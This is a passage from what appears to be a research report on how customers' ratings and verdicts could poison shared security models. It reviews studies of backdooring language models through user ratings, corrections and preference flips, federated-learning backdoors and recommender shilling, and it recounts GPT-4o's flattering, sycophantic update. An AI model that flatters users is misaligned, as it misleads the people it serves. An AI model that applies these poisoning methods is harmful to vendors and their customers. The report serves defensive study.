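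The attackers had guessed some of the main features the models used, including timing, traffic volume and the certificate. Microsoft's team built additional models that used other information, and together the models filtered the fake traffic out of the training data. The team also tested a system that combines many models. When they added ten models that gave random answers, the share of malware the system caught fell only from 96.2% to 95.8%. This suggests that the system tolerates random noise, but it is weaker evidence about poisoning, in which the false signals all point the same way.

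### From rival vendors to customers

The antivirus cases apply most directly to pooled verdicts on files, links and internet addresses, such as a shared blocklist or the scores in Microsoft's TITAN. An automated system can act on somebody else's verdict within hours, and a broad rule can extend a verdict on one item to others that resemble it. In the printer case, this combination let a few hundred files affect hundreds of thousands of customers.

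Much of the scanners' agreement on Panda's test file probably came from one mistake, so agreement alone should not be treated as confirmation. A rule requiring several tenants to agree could have a similar weakness if their analysts all saw the same copilot suggestion before grading an alert.

The people who attacked VirusTotal could upload files but not verdicts, so they had to learn what would make an engine flag a file. A hostile customer would have the advantage of being able to mark an alert as harmless with a click. But a customer needs an account that the vendor can trace and suspend, while VirusTotal's uploaders could hide behind Tor.

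A file is also easier to check than many of the alerts a copilot handles. A laboratory can run a suspicious file or compare it with the developer's original. VirusTotal could collect clean files because a genuine printer installer is harmless everywhere, but nobody could compile an equivalent list of harmless penetration tests or unusual sign-ins.

The antivirus companies also had separate laboratories, so each could refuse to follow the others, as ESET did in the 2010 experiment. Customers A and B of the same security copilot have no second laboratory to check the vendor's verdicts. However, the vendor can correct the error for all its customers at once, much as Microsoft did within eight hours.

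Microsoft could react so quickly because customers complained that their printers had stopped working. Nearly all the known antivirus cases involved false positives, partly because the companies were copying detections. A copilot that learns from closed alerts also takes in "harmless" verdicts. The closest antivirus equivalent is the fake certificate traffic, which Microsoft found through its own monitoring, not a customer's complaint.

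## Experiments on poisoning language models through user ratings

A language model that learns from its users' ratings may be easier to poison than an antivirus engine, because anyone with an account can rate its answers. Researchers have tested this kind of poisoning on chatbots and code generators, but not on a security copilot. Few security vendors confirm that they tune a shared language model on customers' ratings.

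### How ratings change a model

A language model gives every possible answer to a question some probability. Preference tuning, the training on users' ratings described earlier, makes answers like the ones users approved more probable for every tenant that shares the model.

Several training methods compare the new model with a frozen copy of the old one:

shift = log (new model's probability of the answer ÷ old model's probability of the answer)

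An answer's shift is the natural logarithm of the factor by which training changes its probability, so it is about 0.69 if the answer becomes twice as likely and about −0.69 if it becomes half as likely. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) trains on single ratings, raising the shift of answers with a thumbs up and lowering the shift of those with a thumbs down. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) trains on pairs of answers, raising the preferred answer's shift relative to the other's. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) usually relies on a separate reward model, which is trained to predict people's preferences and then scores the language model's answers during training. The same false ratings can have different effects under the three methods.

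Ratings seemed fairly safe for two reasons. Users can rate only what the model has written, so they cannot insert text of their own. Many researchers also thought that preference tuning changed a model's tone and style but not its knowledge.

### LLM Hypnosis

Hilel, Andreas and colleagues (2025) tested both assumptions in *LLM Hypnosis*. Their attacker can only write prompts and rate answers, as any chatbot user can. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes gives a false statement and sometimes an ordinary answer, then approves the false one or rejects the ordinary one. The prompt, answer and rating all enter the training data. The attack works only if the model generalises from the attacker's unusual prompts to other people's plain questions.

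The researchers used open models with 7 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In the basic test, they taught a model about invented animals using 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 200 of these, and the rest stood in for honest users' feedback. The researchers then gave the model a false statement and an ordinary one and checked which it assigned a higher probability. They ran similar tests with false financial news and insecure program code.

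| What the attacker taught | False examples | Other examples | Chose the false answer before | Chose it after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals, with full control of the training examples | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 97% |
| Invented animals, with prompts and ratings only | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 2,000 | 27% | 85% |
| False financial news | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32% | 73% |
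| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The higher figure for invented animals, 65%, comes from a version of the attack in which the attacker's prompts also included the question later users would ask. Limiting the attacker to prompts and ratings therefore weakened the attack but left at least half its effect. The model's score on a short general-knowledge test stayed at around 60%, so a vendor checking only overall quality would not have noticed the attack.

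The news experiment suggests that the number of false ratings matters more than their share of the data. When the researchers increased the honest examples from 2,000 to 10,000, the attacker's share fell from a third to an eleventh, but the attack's success rate fell only from 85% to 73%. This was a mild test of dilution, however. The honest examples were about other subjects, and the model had already trained on that dataset, so they were unlikely to correct the false news. Ratings from people who knew the news was false might have reduced the success rate further.

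In the most worrying result, the attacker taught the model to write code that connects to a website without checking the site's certificate, which would let an eavesdropper intercept the data. In a later version of the study, the researchers asked for code without offering options, and about 60% of the answers were insecure. Hilel and colleagues conclude that a few hundred false ratings can shift a model's behaviour, but the multiple-choice test for code used 2,000.

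### Where the effect was weak

Open-ended answers about invented facts mostly did not change. Even with 5,000 false examples, another language model judged that only 16% of the answers showed the attacker's influence. The multiple-choice test is easier for the attacker because it compares just two statements. A model may rate the false statement above the true one and still write something else in answer to an open-ended question.

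The attack was also much weaker under DPO, where the rate rose from 5% to at most 11%. Hilel and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable, and the abstract of *LLM Hypnosis* for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, states that the effects persist under both, but such a small increase supports a more modest claim. A vendor's choice of training method could matter more than the number of honest users.

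*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar difference between how a model rates answers and what it writes. The researchers used DPO to train a model on preference pairs, 10% of which favoured hostile remarks about AI. The model learned to rate those remarks above the alternatives, but this preference carried over only partly to its own writing. This may be because DPO rewards a wider gap in likelihood between the two answers in a pair. Training can widen that gap by making the rejected answer less likely, without making the attacker's answer likely enough to appear.

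The *LLM Hypnosis* tests covered only a handful of topics and were not run on any commercial system. Companies may already filter out strange prompts or limit how many ratings they accept from one account. Hilel and colleagues contacted major providers about the attack, but providers disclose too little about their training for outsiders to know whether the attack would work.

### Attacks that use written corrections

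Some products learn from corrections as well as ratings. A programmer may edit the code an assistant suggests, and the assistant's maker may collect the edited version. In *FDI*, Sun, Du and colleagues (2024) exploited such corrections in two code generators that they ran on their own computers. The closest equivalent in a security copilot is the explanation an analyst writes when correcting an agent.

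One of the generators worked much like a shared case store. For each request, it found the four most similar past requests and showed them to the language model GPT-3.5 with their answers, some of which users had corrected. Sun and colleagues submitted 94 doctored corrections, along with ordinary feedback on about 184,000 other queries. The system accepted 88 of the 94.

At least one doctored correction then appeared among the four examples for more than half of the 340 test requests. The huge volume of ordinary feedback gave little protection because the software searched for similar requests, and the attacker had chosen the same tasks as the victims. But the model usually did not follow the doctored corrections, and the attacker's content reached the final answer in 0.6% to 8.8% of tests, depending on the attack.

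Some attacks worked far better when they were repeated across examples. The model almost never copied a planted comment, such as a link to a malicious website, when one of the four examples contained it, but copied it 95% to 97% of the time when all four did. A copilot might ignore one old case with a false verdict but follow four with the same false verdict, although this experiment did not involve verdicts.

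The researchers retrained the other generator, a small model with 350 million parameters, on successive batches of corrections. In one attack, they taught it to suggest an outdated, insecure encryption protocol whenever a programmer wrote a particular ordinary comment. With nine doctored corrections among the 85,082 in the latest batch, three such attacks succeeded in 21% to 69% of tests. When 1% of the batch was doctored, all three succeeded in at least 99% of tests.

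Two of the three smallest attacks stopped working after one batch of honest feedback and the third after two, but they worked again when the researchers repeated them. The largest attacks still succeeded in 31% to 96% of tests after four honest batches. A small-scale attacker would therefore have to keep repeating the attack against a vendor that retrains often on new feedback, which gives the vendor more chances to notice.

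Sun and colleagues estimate that an attacker would need about ten accounts in a system where 100,000 users share data and contribute equally. Security products have fewer, larger contributors. If 5,000 tenants contributed equally, each would supply 0.02% of the feedback, twice the share in the nine-correction attack.

The researchers also tried three published methods for finding doctored examples. Two of them discarded 35% and 46% of the corrections when none was doctored. The third discarded only about 2% but caught at most about 3% of the doctored ones. An attacker could also learn a system's simpler filtering rules by submitting different kinds of harmless corrections and seeing which ones affected the next version. Microsoft suspected that the antivirus attackers had run similar tests.

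### Why a few hundred documents can be enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that a larger pool is not necessarily safer. The researchers studied pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the data. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish. The aim was to create a backdoor, so that the model would behave normally until somebody used the trigger.

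The attack worked on every size of model with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of its training data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, a shorter stage that adapts a finished model to a task. When they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

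These results apply only partly to customers' ratings. The attacker wrote each poisoned document in full, whereas a customer who can only rate answers has to get the model to write the false text. No honest document contains a secret trigger, so nothing in the clean data counteracts the poisoning. But honest customers do rate common alerts, and their ratings would contradict a malicious customer's. An alert that almost no other customer receives is more like a secret trigger, because it would get few honest ratings.

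Poison from pretraining must also survive the later stages of training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with false claims planted in public online discussions. After training to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40% of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Preference tuning comes near the end of training, so poisoned ratings have fewer later stages to survive.

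### Attacks on two stages and a defence from 2026

In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied attackers who can poison more than one stage of training. They trained models with up to 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase. Poisoned fine-tuning examples worked at first, but preference tuning on clean data reduced the attack's success rate almost to zero. Poisoning the preference data by reversing 2% of the preferences made the attack succeed every time on the smallest model under DPO, but reversing even 5% had little effect under PPO.

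Poisoning both the fine-tuning examples and the preferences was much more effective than poisoning either alone. Under DPO, about 22 poisoned fine-tuning examples, with no more than 1% of the preferences reversed, were enough for nearly complete success. Under PPO, the attack worked only when it combined the two. A vendor that collects both written corrections and ratings could therefore test each separately, find both safe, and miss an attacker who uses both.

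DPO was the more vulnerable method here but the more resistant one in *LLM Hypnosis*. The attackers' different access and goals may explain this. Sanderson and colleagues edited the preference data directly and attached a trigger that no honest example used. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* could only influence training through ratings and wanted to change answers to ordinary questions. The results don't justify calling either method safe.

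A careful attacker can also choose which preferences to falsify. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, showed how to pick a small set of preferences to reverse so that DPO moves a model towards the attacker's goal. Their method relies on a property of a simplified type of model. Each preference pushes the model in some direction during training, and reversing it always changes that push by the same amount:

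size of the change = β × distance between the two answers

Here β controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one, and the distance is between the lists of numbers that describe each answer. The formula does not depend on which answer the user preferred or how far training has progressed, so a defender can calculate its value in advance too.

The same researchers built a defence on this in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026). Suppose a vendor believes that at most 50 of its preferences are false. It ranks its preferences by how much damage each would do if somebody had reversed it, then removes the top 50 or gives them less weight. The vendor doesn't have to work out which preferences are false. Each false preference that remains can do only limited damage, and Yang, Xu and Lai prove a limit on how far these preferences can move the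 model.

The preferences that can do the most harm if false are also the ones the model can learn most from if true. If only a few customers have seen a new attack technique, the defence might discard the verdicts that best distinguish it from normal activity. The vendor must also guess a maximum number of false preferences, which is difficult if it doesn't know how many accounts an attacker controls. The proof covers only the simplified models, although the researchers also ran preliminary experiments with small models of a more complex kind.

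### GPT-4o's sycophancy

In April 2025, users' ratings helped to make OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, with no attacker involved. After an update, the model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and noted that 500 million people a week shared one default personality.

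OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. During training, OpenAI scores the model's answers on several measures, such as correctness and safety. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse. The company did not measure how much of the shift came from ratings and how much from changes to memory and training data.

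OpenAI released the new model after tests that mostly looked good, although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, but the company judged such trials partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that it had added to training. Microsoft's tests of Copilot Guided Response have a similar weakness.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had noticed a problem and changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. This case is good evidence that pooled ratings can change a deployed model for everyone, and that a large company's tests can miss the problem. It provides little evidence about what a single hostile user could do, because the ratings came from a vast number of people who tended to favor the same kind of response.

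Honest analysts could share a bias as well. Busy analysts might approve more of a copilot that lets them close alerts quickly. If a vendor trained on those ratings, the copilot could start to label too many alerts harmless. Vendors could limit this by treating approval as one measure among several. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a chatbot whose makers trained a reward model to predict "love" reactions from users. The model's predictions closely matched live reactions across ten past updates, but the researchers warn that on its own it would overweight a positive tone. They combine it with checks for accuracy and safety.

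Some companies now learn from users much faster. In March 2026, Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, said it was adjusting its model based on users' reactions and producing a new version every five hours. A company on that schedule could produce about ten versions in the two days that OpenAI took to recognise its mistake.

### What would have to be true of a security copilot

*LLM Hypnosis* would apply directly only if the vendor trained a shared language model on ratings together with the questions and answers they refer to, and if the attacker had some control over the copilot's answers. An attacker has plenty of control in a chat window but less over an agent that starts automatically when an alert appears, although a tenant could stage suspicious activity on its own computers to influence what the agent sees.

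One tenant would probably have to send hundreds of ratings to poison the model, which would stand out in a small pool. The ten organisations that graded Microsoft's threat-hunting agent most often gave about 25 grades each in 120 days. If one tenant sent 200 and the vendor accepted them, they would make up 16% of the enlarged pool. In a busier product, 200 ratings might attract no attention, and work by Souly and colleagues suggests that the larger pool would not necessarily dilute their effect.

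As with a shared classifier, the attacker would do best to target a subject on which honest customers give little feedback, such as a rare administrative tool that criminals also use.

In triage, a copilot chooses between a few labels, much like the models in the multiple-choice tests, where false ratings worked best. But the copilot also has evidence to read, such as the text of an email or a record of what a program did. The models in *LLM Hypnosis* answered from memory, so the experiments did not test whether false ratings could make a model disregard evidence it had just read.

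Finally, the false lesson would have to last until the attacker needed it. Later honest feedback might erase it, as it did in the smaller attacks by Sun and colleagues. Moving the copilot to a new language model would also remove it, unless the vendor tuned the new model on the same stored ratings.

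## Lessons from federated learning and recommender systems

Researchers were studying how far a dishonest minority can move a shared result long before chatbots learned from users' ratings. Much of this work is on federated learning, in which many participants train one model without handing over their data, and on recommender systems, which use some people's ratings to predict what others will like. In both, the operator combines contributions from parties it can't fully trust, and researchers have measured how the damage changes with the number of attackers.

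### How a server averages its participants' work

Federated learning runs in rounds. A server sends the current model to some or all of the participants, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each participant trains the model a little further on its own data and returns an update, which contains the resulting changes to the model's parameters. The server averages the updates, applies the result and begins another round. Google introduced the method and uses it to predict the next word in Gboard, its phone keyboard.

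Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, give this formula for one round:

new model = old model + (η ÷ n) × sum of the updates

Here n is the total number of participants, and η is a setting that controls how far one round moves the model. If all n take part and η is 1, the model moves by the plain average of their updates.

Many platforms weight each participant by its share of the data. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, define the weight as:

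weight = participant's training examples ÷ all participants' training examples in that round

When federated learning weights participants by how much data they have, a participant with ten times the data counts ten times as much, just as a SOC that grades ten times as many alerts supplies ten times as many examples to a shared classifier.

A plain average has no protection against an extreme value. Suppose a model has one parameter, now set at 2.0, and ten participants. Nine honest ones each propose to raise it by 0.1. If the tenth proposes to lower it by 0.1, the average change is 0.08 and the parameter becomes 2.08, close to the 2.1 that the others proposed. But if the tenth proposes to lower it by 10.9, the updates add up to −10, the average change is −1 and the parameter becomes 1.0. By changing the size of its update, an attacker can set the parameter to almost any value. Real models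 have millions of parameters, and the same arithmetic applies to each.

A customer who grades alerts sends verdicts, and the vendor does the training. The customer therefore cannot submit an altered model update, and a false verdict normally enters as one training example among many. Researchers distinguish model poisoning, in which the attacker submits an altered update, from data poisoning, in which the attacker only supplies false data and ordinary training turns it into an update. False verdicts are data poisoning, so the most alarming results in this field, which come from model poisoning, mostly do not apply to a security copilot.

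### A backdoor from one participant

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested both attacks. In one experiment, 100 participants trained an image classifier, and the server chose ten of them at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label cars with a chosen feature, such as green paint or a striped wall behind them, as birds, and to label everything else correctly. Only the attacker had training images with that feature.

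The attacker trained a model with this backdoor and multiplied its changes by 100 before sending them. A single update immediately raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% without reducing the model's accuracy on ordinary images. The effect then faded gradually as honest participants kept training. When the attacker used false data without scaling up the update, one round had no effect.

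Attackers who took part repeatedly did better, but false data still worked much less well than scaled updates. An attacker who controlled 1% of the participants and scaled their updates did as well as one who controlled 20% and relied on false data. The researchers also trained a model to predict the next word in posts by about 83,000 Reddit users. The attacker wanted this model to finish a particular sentence with a chosen word, such as a brand name. With scaled updates, about eight users were enough for this to work half the time on average. With false data, the attacker needed 400 users according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5% of users (about 2,100) according to its results. Either figure is at least 50 times the number needed with scaled updates.

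The backdoor for green cars faded faster than the one for striped walls, and backdoors for common sentences faded faster than those for unusual ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues suspect that honest participants had data resembling the green cars and common sentences, so their updates overwrote those backdoors. A false lesson about an everyday alert should fade for the same reason, while one about an alert that few customers see might persist.

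Some federated learning systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, which hides each participant's update from the server, so the operator cannot trace a bad update to its sender. By contrast, a vendor that pools verdicts usually knows which tenant each came from, so it can investigate an odd result and remove that tenant's contribution before the next training run.

### Attacks that survive robust averaging

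By 2019 researchers had proposed averaging rules meant to withstand extreme updates. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack meant to defeat them, in which the attacker controlled 20 of 100 participants. In each round the attacker estimated which way each parameter would move if everybody were honest, then sent values that pushed it the other way, but not so far that the rule would exclude them all.

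The table gives the share of test images that a neural network misclassified. The attacker knew the averaging rule but had no access to honest participants' data. Krum keeps only the update most similar to the others, trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, and median takes the middle value.

| Images | Averaging rule | No attack | False labels | Crafted updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
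| Handwritten digits | Krum | 11% | 10% | 75% |
| Handwritten digits | Trimmed mean | 6% | 7% | 14% |
| Handwritten digits | Median | 6% | 16% | 28% |
| Tissue samples | Krum | 29% | 43% | 73% |
| Tissue samples | Trimmed mean | 17% | 37% | 69% |
| Tissue samples | Median | 17% | 17% | 57% |

Crafted updates did serious damage under every rule. False labels, which more closely resemble false verdicts, made no difference in some cases and roughly doubled the errors in others. Fang and colleagues found that their own attacks became effective once the attacker controlled more than 10% to 15% of the participants.

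Errors also tended to rise as the participants' data became less alike, with or without an attack. The researchers suggest that malicious updates are harder to spot when honest updates vary more. Differences in how customers' SOCs grade alerts could make false verdicts harder to spot in the same way.

### The argument over realistic numbers

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, thought nobody could control a fifth of the participants. Gboard had about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million phones to control 25% of them. The researchers put the realistic limit at 0.1% of participants for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the phones themselves.

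At those shares, even a plain average held up fairly well. Data poisoning lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1% on a set of everyday images and from 85.4% to 85.3% on shopping records. On handwriting, the paper gives the loss as two percentage points in one place and about five in another. Model poisoning lowered accuracy by about four points on the everyday images and nine on the shopping records. With simple defences, nearly all the losses were below one point.

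Random selection of participants provides much of the protection against model poisoning. In the handwriting test, the server chose 50 of 34,000 participants in each round. An attacker who controlled 0.01% of them, three or four participants, would have one chosen in only about one round in 200. A vendor that retrains every week on its customers' stored grades lacks this protection, because a false grade can be included in every training run until somebody removes it or it becomes too old to use.

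Shejwalkar and colleagues also assumed that the operator already stops people from creating large numbers of Sybil accounts, which look independent but belong to one party. Fang and colleagues assumed instead that an attacker could add many fake devices and so make up a large share of the total. The first assumption is probably closer to the truth for a security vendor, since extra tenants are costly to create. But a vendor has thousands of customers rather than a billion, and one tenant in 1,000 is already 0.1% of the total.

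The same paper also tests a setting that seems closer to security products, federated learning among up to 100 organisations such as banks and hospitals. It finds that data poisoning had no effect there, even with plain averaging. However, the attacker controlled only a small percentage of the organisations' users, such as a bank's customers, so the false data was a small part of the total. The result may not hold for a hostile organisation that supplies most of the examples of one kind.

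The researchers dismissed model poisoning among organisations as impractical because an attacker would have to break into a professionally run company and stay there. But an attacker may need only a stolen login to submit false verdicts, and the ConnectWise incident showed that one credential can give access to many organisations' tenants.

More fundamentally, this study cannot settle the matter for security copilots because it tested only untargeted attacks, which try to make a model worse at everything. A criminal who wants one phishing campaign to succeed has no interest in that. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that earlier research used simple false labels to plant a backdoor despite the best available defences, while false labels aimed at overall accuracy achieved nothing. The two sides of the dispute therefore disagree less than they seem to. A few attackers will struggle to reduce the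 overall accuracy of a large shared model, but they may still be able to corrupt its answer to one narrow question.

Chen and colleagues have since tested backdoors under similarly realistic conditions, using models for images, text and tables, with 1% to 10% of participants malicious, random selection and uneven data. Attacks that looked reliable in idealised tests became unstable and depended heavily on the dataset, and several either stopped working or visibly harmed the model's ordinary accuracy. Scaling up an update, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues did, caused such harm, so their attack is easier to notice than the original experiments suggested. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also considers that attack less realistic in practice and warns that a backdoor from a single participant may fade.

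These results favour the sceptics, though Chen and colleagues concentrated on phones and similar devices, not organisations. Their survey of 14 federated learning platforms and simulators is less reassuring, because only three listed any defence against poisoning and most relied on simple averaging. Better defences exist, at least in the laboratory. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) reports one that held the success rate of six backdoor attacks to 1.51% on average.

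### Tests on intrusion and malware detection

Some federated experiments use security data. In *BRFID* (2026), three participants each held part of a well-known collection of recorded network traffic and trained their own decision trees to recognise attacks. The combined forest of 300 trees, 100 from each participant, decided by majority vote. When one participant reversed labels in its data, the forest's accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points, even though the attacker supplied a third of the trees.

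This protection would fail if 51 of the 200 honest trees voted with the attacker's 100, making the vote 151 to 149. That will rarely happen with this traffic, because each participant alone could classify it with more than 99.9% accuracy. Customers' alerts are much less clear, as the error rate of Copilot Guided Response suggests, so a quarter of the honest trees could be wrong about many of them.

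The federated forest also limits false labels to the attacker's own trees, whereas Guided Response trains one forest on everybody's grades, so false grades can enter any tree. Keeping the trees separate also exposed the attacker, whose model became much less accurate on test data while the honest participants' models stayed stable. A vendor could do something similar by training a small test model on each large tenant's grades and looking for models that perform badly. This would catch a tenant that reverses labels wholesale more easily than one that falsifies labels for a single technique.

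Other studies in this area use far more attackers than a vendor is likely to face. *SecureDyn-FL* (2026), a study of intrusion detection for internet-connected devices, tests its defence at an attack rate of 50%. That is a useful stress test, but it doesn't show what one bad customer among thousands could do.

In an experiment in *Federated Art Chase* (2026), one malicious participant relabelled its images of circles as donuts. It had only 31 of the 1,381 circle images in the training data, or 2%. The shared model then mistook 3 of 500 circles for donuts, the same number as without an attack. False labels worked only when they covered most of the circle images.

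This result is reassuring for common types of alert, where a customer that supplies 2% of the grades would probably change nothing. It is worrying for rare types, because the attack's effect depended on the attacker's share of the one category. If a vendor's pool contains just 40 examples of an alert and one customer graded 31 of them, that customer has relabelled most of the category. The vendor would miss this if it checked only the customer's share of the whole pool, which might be a tiny fraction of 1%.

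Older research on malware detectors trained without federated learning supports the same conclusion. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025) reviews an experiment in which researchers poisoned 15% of the training data to hide selected malware. The detector then missed more than 80% of that malware, while its performance on other files barely changed. In another experiment, a program that had sorted malware into 40 groups put everything into one group after researchers added crafted samples amounting to 5% of the data.

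The first of these results is close to what a dishonest customer might want, but 15% is a lot of data. In the smallest regional pool that Freitas and Gharib describe, 15% would be about 1,300 graded incidents. That is more than eight times the average number per organisation in their published sample, and that many false grades should attract attention.

### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Shilling is the use of fake user profiles to promote or demote an item in a recommender system. Mobasher, Burke and colleagues (2007), in *Toward trustworthy recommender systems*, call these push and nuke attacks. Their definition, quoted in the blog post *Attacking recommender systems* (2008), says that each profile consists of biased ratings attached to an invented identity and includes a rating for the target item. The attacker does only what any user can do, so shilling resembles false verdicts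 more closely than an altered model update does.

The best-known measurements date from 2004. In *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, Lam and Riedl used about a million ratings from MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by their research group. The ratings, from 1 to 5, covered 7,463 users and 3,404 films. They added 25, 50 or 100 fake users to promote or demote 22 films. Each fake user gave those films the highest or lowest possible rating and rated every other film close to its average, to resemble as many real users as possible.

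They attacked two methods of prediction. The user-based method finds up to 20 people who have rated the film and whose tastes resemble the user's. It then calculates:

predicted rating = user's average rating + weighted average of (neighbour's rating of the film − neighbour's average rating)

More similar neighbours get more weight. The item-based method instead averages the user's own ratings of up to 20 similar films. The table shows how far the attacks moved the predicted ratings of the target films, in points on the five-point scale.

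| Fake users | User-based, promoting | User-based, demoting | Item-based, promoting | Item-based, demoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | +1.03 | −0.66 | +0.36 | −0.33 |
| 50 | +1.19 | −0.82 | +0.43 | −0.35 |
| 100 | +1.30 | −0.96 | +0.47 | −0.36 |

The item-based method was more resistant, probably because every rating it averages comes from the person who receives the prediction. Fake users can only affect which films the software considers similar. A cruder attack, in which the fake users rated the other films without knowing their averages, moved item-based predictions by less than 0.1 points but raised user-based ones by 0.5 to 0.83 points.

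Increasing the number of fake users from 25 to 100 added only about a quarter to the effect. People's recommendations changed more than the predicted ratings suggest. Under the user-based method, a user's top 40 films included an average of 0.57 of the 22 targets before the attack and about 11.5 after 100 fake users promoted them. Under the item-based method, the same attack raised the average from 0.24 to about 0.5.

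The attack's hundred fake users were only 1.3% of all users, but each rated all 3,404 films, so together they supplied a quarter of the ratings. Lam and Riedl admitted that an operator could easily spot users with so many ratings. A security vendor would presumably also notice a new tenant that graded more alerts than most large companies do.

The operator's usual quality check, the average prediction error across all users and films, would have been less help because it rose by at most 0.023 points. Lam and Riedl thought that monitoring this error might reveal some attacks but would miss many effective ones. An acceptance test based on overall accuracy, like the one for Guided Response, has the same weakness.

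Shilling can also bias the ratings of honest users. Lam and Riedl cite an experiment in which people's ratings moved towards the predictions they saw, even when researchers had manipulated those predictions. An analyst who accepts a poisoned suggestion would likewise add an honest-looking grade in its favour to the pool.

### Why items with few ratings move most easily

Part of the reason is that a single rating changes an average more when there are fewer ratings. If a film has four ratings that average 2, one rating of 5 raises the average to 2.6. With 400 ratings and the same average, it adds less than 0.01.

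The user-based method makes the problem worse, because only people who have rated a film can count as neighbours. One target film had seven ratings, so at most seven real people could influence a prediction for it, and fake users could take the other 13 of the 20 neighbour places if their ratings were similar enough to the user's. The most popular target had 2,654 ratings, so a fake user could get a place only by resembling the user more closely than nearly all of those people did.

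The measurements only partly support this. Under the user-based method, a film's popularity explained about 87% of the variation in how much the largest promotion attack increased its appearances in people's top 40. The item-based method showed no such pattern, and popularity was a poor guide to how far predicted ratings moved. Items with few ratings are therefore a weak spot in some systems, but how weak depends on the system's design.

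Lam and Riedl worried most about new films, which have few ratings and are the most profitable to promote. One long-standing MovieLens user was convinced that people were manipulating these films' ratings. The researchers looked hard for signs of this and found none, but they still advised operators to get the first ratings of a new item from a trusted source, such as professional critics. A security vendor could do the same by having its own analysts grade the first examples of a new alert type.

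In later simulations, even the item-based method was vulnerable to a segment attack, in which fake users pose as fans of one genre, such as horror, to promote a film to real fans of that genre. Modern recommenders often use neural networks, which can also be poisoned. *Balancing Accuracy Robustness and Explainability* found that one such model, NeuMF, was accurate on data about Amazon's electronics products but susceptible to false data. In *Shilling Attacks on Recommender Systems*, an episode of the Data Skeptic podcast, the Walmart engineer Aditya Chichani discusses why collaborative filtering, the family of methods that predict one person's taste from other people's ratings, is particularly prone to this weakness.

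### From films to alerts

A few false verdicts can skew the results for a rare alert type, just as a few false ratings can skew the score of a film with few ratings. Verdicts, however, are easier to check than tastes. A film service cannot prove that a user did not enjoy a film, so it has to look for suspicious patterns in the ratings. A security vendor can often check the link or file itself, or see whether an internet address later took part in an attack. If a customer's verdicts keep contradicting this evidence, the vendor can discard them and treat the customer's later verdicts with suspicion. The vendor also has more reason to investigate a rare alert than a film service has to investigate an obscure film.

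Benign positives, such as alerts set off by an authorized penetration test, are a large exception. The verdict depends on what the customer intended, which is nearly as hard for the vendor to check as a recommender user's tastes. The comparison with recommender systems is therefore weakest for phishing pages and malware, which look malicious to anyone who examines them properly, and strongest for unusual but possibly legitimate activity inside a company's network.

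The federated experiments with false labels are the better guide to classifiers that a vendor retrains on customers' grades. They suggest that a small customer can do little to change how the classifier handles common alerts, and that overall accuracy will not reveal an attack on a rare alert. The experiments with scaled or crafted updates would matter only if a vendor let customers' own computers train part of the shared model.

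Shilling is a closer parallel for systems that collect opinions about individual items, such as a shared blocklist or a reputation score. A newly registered web address with two reports is like a new film with few ratings, and a hostile customer could change the outcome with a third report if the list accepts reports without checking them. KnowBe4's list should resist this because its researchers examine every entry. Microsoft's TITAN is more exposed in principle, because it averages neighbours' scores much like the user-based film prediction does. TITAN's scores stay between 0 and 1, so nobody can send the equivalent of the update of −10.9. But if an unknown address has only one neighbour with a score, it inherits that score.

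Shared case stores have a similar weakness. A copilot that looks up the most similar past cases will find many for a common alert, but for a rare alert it may find only three, all closed by the same customer.

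## Limiting how much any one customer can change

A vendor that pools verdicts can limit how much each tenant can change a shared result. It can also require agreement or proof before acting on that result, and keep records so it can undo mistakes.

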